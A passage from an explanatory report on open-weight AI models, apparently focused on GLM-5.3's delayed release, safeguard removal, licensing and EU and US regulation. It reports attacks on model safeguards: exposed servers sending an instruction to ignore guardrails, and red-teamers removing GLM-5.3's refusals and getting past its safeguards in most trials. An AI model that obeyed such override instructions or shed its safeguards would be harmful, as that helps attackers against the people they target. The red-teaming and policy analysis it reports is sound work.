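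At least 201 of the computers, about one in 870, gave the model a standard instruction to ignore its guardrails. The true number is higher, because SentinelLABS could see only some of the instructions. The instruction doesn't prove misuse, since a novelist might use it too. The scan missed every computer that its owner had set up properly, including any that a careful criminal was using.

Axios saw screenshots of Russian-language forums where hackers discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions show interest and perhaps intent. In the same article, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security says much of the AI-written malware found so far isn't very good, and most criminals still lack the skill to use AI on a large scale.

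The evidence that models run at home have caused serious harm is weak, but the lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring, because a local model has no provider to report misuse. The ransomware files are more informative because the attackers exposed them by accident, so no AI company chose what to disclose. They suggest that in autumn 2026 at least some capable criminals preferred hosted models, though that could change if hosts became stricter.

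### What openness gives to defenders and researchers

When a model runs locally, no outside company sees what users send it, which protects private data but also hides misuse. Security teams often work with passwords, customer records and descriptions of unfixed flaws, which they may not be allowed to send to an outside company. Sealed hardware of the kind Lee describes offers much of this privacy without requiring users to buy an expensive computer, but it also prevents the host from noticing abuse.

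Defenders need capable models too. According to Axios, GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws when the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep tested it. Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend to people who want nearly the best available for such work. A defender who has the weights can also adapt the model to a particular network, and doesn't risk a provider's update making it refuse to read malware.

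Access to the weights also helps safety research, and AISI says some of its own work on understanding models from the inside requires it. Arditi and colleagues couldn't have found the refusal direction through a chat window, and O'Brien and colleagues had to alter their filtered models to test how well the filtering lasted. Developers of closed models can also learn from the weaknesses such research has exposed.

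Most of these benefits, like most of the risks, come from releasing the weights. Researchers can inspect a model on rented processors, and a large company can run it in its own data centre. Running a model at home matters most to people and organisations without those resources, such as a freelance security researcher or a small charity with confidential files.

A local model keeps data private only if the computer is secure. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Nearly half of the exposed computers that SentinelLABS found offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or call other programs. A stranger could use such a model to send spam at the owner's expense, or ask it to summarise the owner's private documents.

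## What can developers and governments do about models anyone can download?

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterwards. Z.ai produced the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It appeared about three months after Z.ai had to decide what to do with GLM-5.3.

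### Before release

Developers have options between keeping a model closed and publishing it. They can let a few vetted partners test it, then offer it on their own service, then approve individual downloads, and publish the weights last. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their plans while they still control the model.

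Requiring approval for downloads is the weakest of these controls. Hugging Face lets a publisher review each request by hand, as the demonstration page *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* shows, but every approved person gets a complete copy. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights were on file-sharing networks within about a week.

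Tse and colleagues also argue that developers should set stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones. A developer has to consider what a skilled team could turn the weights into and then share with everyone else, which is the purpose of the worst-case tests described earlier. The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies with their refusals removed | Publish the weights with documentation |
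| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protection | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for severe harm | Suspend or postpone the release |

If the last stage of a yellow-zone release is a public download, the protections of the earlier stages end there, and the model is as capable as it was on the first day. Staging reduces the risk only if the developer learns something that makes it change or cancel the release, or if other people use the time to prepare.

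### What did GLM-5.3's two-week delay achieve?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for safety work. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card (2026) says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company expanded the later stages of training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but hadn't intended it to become so much better at exploiting them.

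Selected security partners tested the model first, and other customers could soon use it through Z.ai's service. On 28 August Z.ai announced that anyone could download the weights, as the Chinese site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). (One account dates the upload to 25 August.)

The delay set a precedent for other Chinese developers. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Wagner isn't a fully independent observer, because Concordia later wrote the framework with Z.ai.

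There is less evidence that the delay made the downloaded model safer. A month after the release, Anthropic still got past the model's safeguards in most trials. Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but it conceded at launch that it couldn't control how people modify or use the published weights, according to Axios.

Outsiders also can't tell what Z.ai found in the two weeks of evaluation. The model card reports results on 16 benchmarks, three of them about hacking, but none on refusals or tampering. Z.ai may have found no problems, found some and fixed them, or released the model despite them.

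The delay could also have given defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers had the model. Z.ai keeps a public register of flaws found with the help of its models. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), by the Italian IT company noze, reports that on 18 August the register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them rated high or critical. Details of only 53 were public. The rest were under embargo, which normally means that the software's maintainers are still working on a fix.

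Two weeks is very little time for a list of that length, and checking reports is slow. In one experiment that noze cites, AI agents produced 759 crashes in 60 software projects, from which manual checking confirmed nine new flaws. The register also doesn't measure GLM-5.3 alone, since one security company, Clouditera, submitted 56% of the entries.

Anthropic gave defenders a much longer head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations from April 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws. The ordinary lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time. UK AISI estimated that lag at four to seven months for hacking and presents it as time for organisations with access to the best closed models to act. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the lag by about a tenth.

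The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash got less attention. Z.ai had published its weights by 27 August, after people had tried it under the name Ox Alpha, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). By 2 September it had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the main model. Flash built a working Chrome attack in Anthropic's tests, and it fits on a desktop Mac. A delay that focuses on the main model can miss the smaller version, which more people will run.

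### The licence

GLM-5.3 also came with a new licence, which noze describes in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026). It follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition for companies that sell access to the model. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition doesn't apply to companies that build the model into a product for end users or only forward requests to another host.

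The threshold probably affects only the largest cloud companies, which tend to already have filters and staff who deal with abuse. A small host with no filters needs no review. If the aim were only to reduce misuse, a rule based on how a host protects its service would make more sense than one based on revenue, so Z.ai may also want some leverage over big competitors. The licence lets private users run and retrain the model freely. Flash has the MIT licence without the review condition.

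### After release

Tse and colleagues see the sites that host and distribute models as the main remaining point of control once the weights are public. A site such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope can check who publishes a model, attach warnings and remove pages. A small share of publishers accounts for most downloads of models with weakened safeguards, so removing their pages would probably make such models harder for casual users to find.

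Enforcement is difficult, however. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that people who upload modified copies often leave out the use restrictions. Researchers can sometimes work out which model a copy descends from, or hide an identifying mark in the weights, but a determined publisher can defeat both methods. If a site removes a publisher's page, the publisher can also move to another site, perhaps in a different country.

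By the time a site acts, many copies already exist. The GLM-5.3 page has shown 410,074 downloads in one month and links to 37 quantised versions. Fewer people than that downloaded the model, because one person or company may download the files many times, but nobody has a list of where the copies are.

Licences depend on users obeying them or on someone taking violators to court, and a developer can't sue a private user it doesn't know about. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

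None of these measures affects a copy on a home computer, because the user can run it without contacting anyone else. A program like llama.cpp doesn't check whether the licence is still valid or whether the model's Hugging Face page still exists. A developer could write a program that does check, but the user can run the same weights in a different one.

Encryption might change this for future models. Tse and colleagues describe early proposals in which a model runs only after the processor receives an authorised key. Nobody has shown that this works for the largest models, and it can't protect weights already published unencrypted. It would also take away much of what people value in open weights, since whoever issues the keys could refuse to give someone a key.

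Warnings to defenders work differently because they protect the target and require no access to the model. Once a company has installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can't use any copy of any model to exploit that flaw against it. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues include DNA suppliers' checks on customer orders in the defence against misuse in biology. These protections work against home copies as well as hosted ones, but only where people put them in place.

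### What does the law require, and of whom?

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for open-weight models. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence must still meet the copyright and training data requirements, but they don't have to prepare the technical documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

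These exemptions end if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that it does when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models to the list. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are open. A common approximation shows which models this covers:

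training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

With 40 billion active parameters, GLM-5.3 would reach 10²⁵ operations after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Developers of large models typically use tens of trillions, so GLM-5.3 could be above or below that threshold. Either way, its licence probably rules out the open-source exemptions, because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that impose extra conditions on users above a certain size.

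A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues write that it stresses safeguards before release and clear information for later users because developers can hardly monitor open weights after release.

The Act can also treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider. As Tse and colleagues summarise the test, the changes must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modification roughly meets this test if it used more than a third of the original training computation.

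Removing refusals takes nowhere near that much. If GLM-5.3's training used 20 trillion tokens, it took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 1.6 × 10²⁴. Anthropic used 2,200 GPU-hours to remove the model's refusals. Even if each graphics card performed 10¹⁵ operations every second without pause, the total would be

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ operations

That is about 1/200 of the threshold for making Anthropic the new provider. Quantisation usually involves little or no training, so it falls even further below the threshold. The threshold covers companies that retrain a model on a huge scale, but misses the cheap change that most weakens the model's safeguards. It is only indicative, and the Commission could judge an unusual case differently.

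California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and counts only computation that the developer itself used. It probably covers neither GLM-5.3, which would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, nor Kimi K3, which would need about 160 trillion.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Does it bind a private person who quantises or alters a model for personal use? |
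|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; above the threshold, also test it, reduce risks and report incidents | No |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish a safety framework | No |
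| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |

The AI Act's duties for providers apply to people who supply a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The Act exempts individuals who use AI systems for purely personal purposes from its duties on users. The position of someone who publishes an altered model is less clear, but they would still fall far short of the Commission's threshold for a new provider. Ordinary criminal law still applies, so breaking into a company's computer systems with a local model is the same crime as doing it with a hosted one.

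The AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, that could end official downloads and commercial use in the EU, but not private use of copies already downloaded.

Elsewhere, few rules specifically cover open-weight models. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed them in July 2025, the United States had no binding federal rules for such models, and China's 2023 measures on generative AI dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. China's cybersecurity standards committee has since called on model providers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and to tell users about the risks, according to Tse and colleagues. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models.

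### Should the most capable models be open?

Anthropic objects to powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. Fasano and colleagues argue that GLM-5.3 significantly increases malicious users' ability to hack, though they accept that it can also help defenders. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, calls advanced Chinese models a growing threat to the United States and counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights.

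That count makes the problem hard to solve through American law. The United States can restrict its own developers and the companies that host Chinese models on its territory, but it can't stop a developer in Beijing from publishing model weights. Restraint by one developer also has a limited effect. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the model was clearly better than its open rival Kimi K3 at turning flaws into attacks, so withholding it would have kept a real advance from attackers. But DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, another strong hacking model, in September, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in early November, so withholding GLM-5.3 would have delayed attackers by perhaps two to ten weeks.

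Joint restraint by all Chinese developers would achieve more. By Raschka's December figures, the best American open-weight model was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. If American models had been the only open ones, attackers would have had to wait roughly three months longer for an equally capable one. That is long enough to fix many flaws, though it would only postpone the problem.

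Supporters of openness worry more about a few companies controlling the strongest tools. At the launch, Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools too, and it offered to audit selected projects. Z.ai, like Anthropic, has a commercial interest in its position. Tse and colleagues add that open weights increase competition and let poorer countries study and adapt advanced models.

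The spread of releases across countries supports part of this argument, because no single government or company can take every capable open model away from its users. But power remains quite concentrated. Only a few organisations can train such models, the largest ones need a data centre to run, and a developer can stop publishing whenever it chooses, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. A country that switches from American companies to open Chinese models can keep the models it already has, but it depends on Chinese developers to release new ones.

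In comments quoted by traeai, Lambert called GLM-5.3 another step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong hacking skills. If he is right, governments will achieve more by helping people fix their software than by trying to prevent releases. Delaying releases would still have some value, because fixes take time.

Özcan and colleagues propose a graded approach, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show that it is safe. They could fully open models with little potential for harm, but would share more dangerous ones only with vetted researchers or keep them on a hosted service. A small translation model would then not face the same restrictions as a model skilled at hacking. Tse and colleagues propose zones that follow the same idea.

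A graded system works only if developers in different countries grade models similarly. Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. There are some signs of common practice. A Chinese developer has helped write a framework for staged release, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested a Chinese model before its weights were due to be released. But those institutes can't block a foreign release, and under the framework the developer decides which zone its model belongs in. Z.ai and Concordia cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't assign it to a zone.

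Countries also differ in how much harm they can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend taking this into account, so a model could be acceptable in a society with good defences but too dangerous elsewhere. But a public download reaches every country, so a limit that suits a well-defended one may be too loose for one whose hospitals run old, unpatched software. An agreement on limits would need to include the few developers whose open models come close to the frontier. Most of them are Chinese, which gives China's government more influence over the outcome than any other government.
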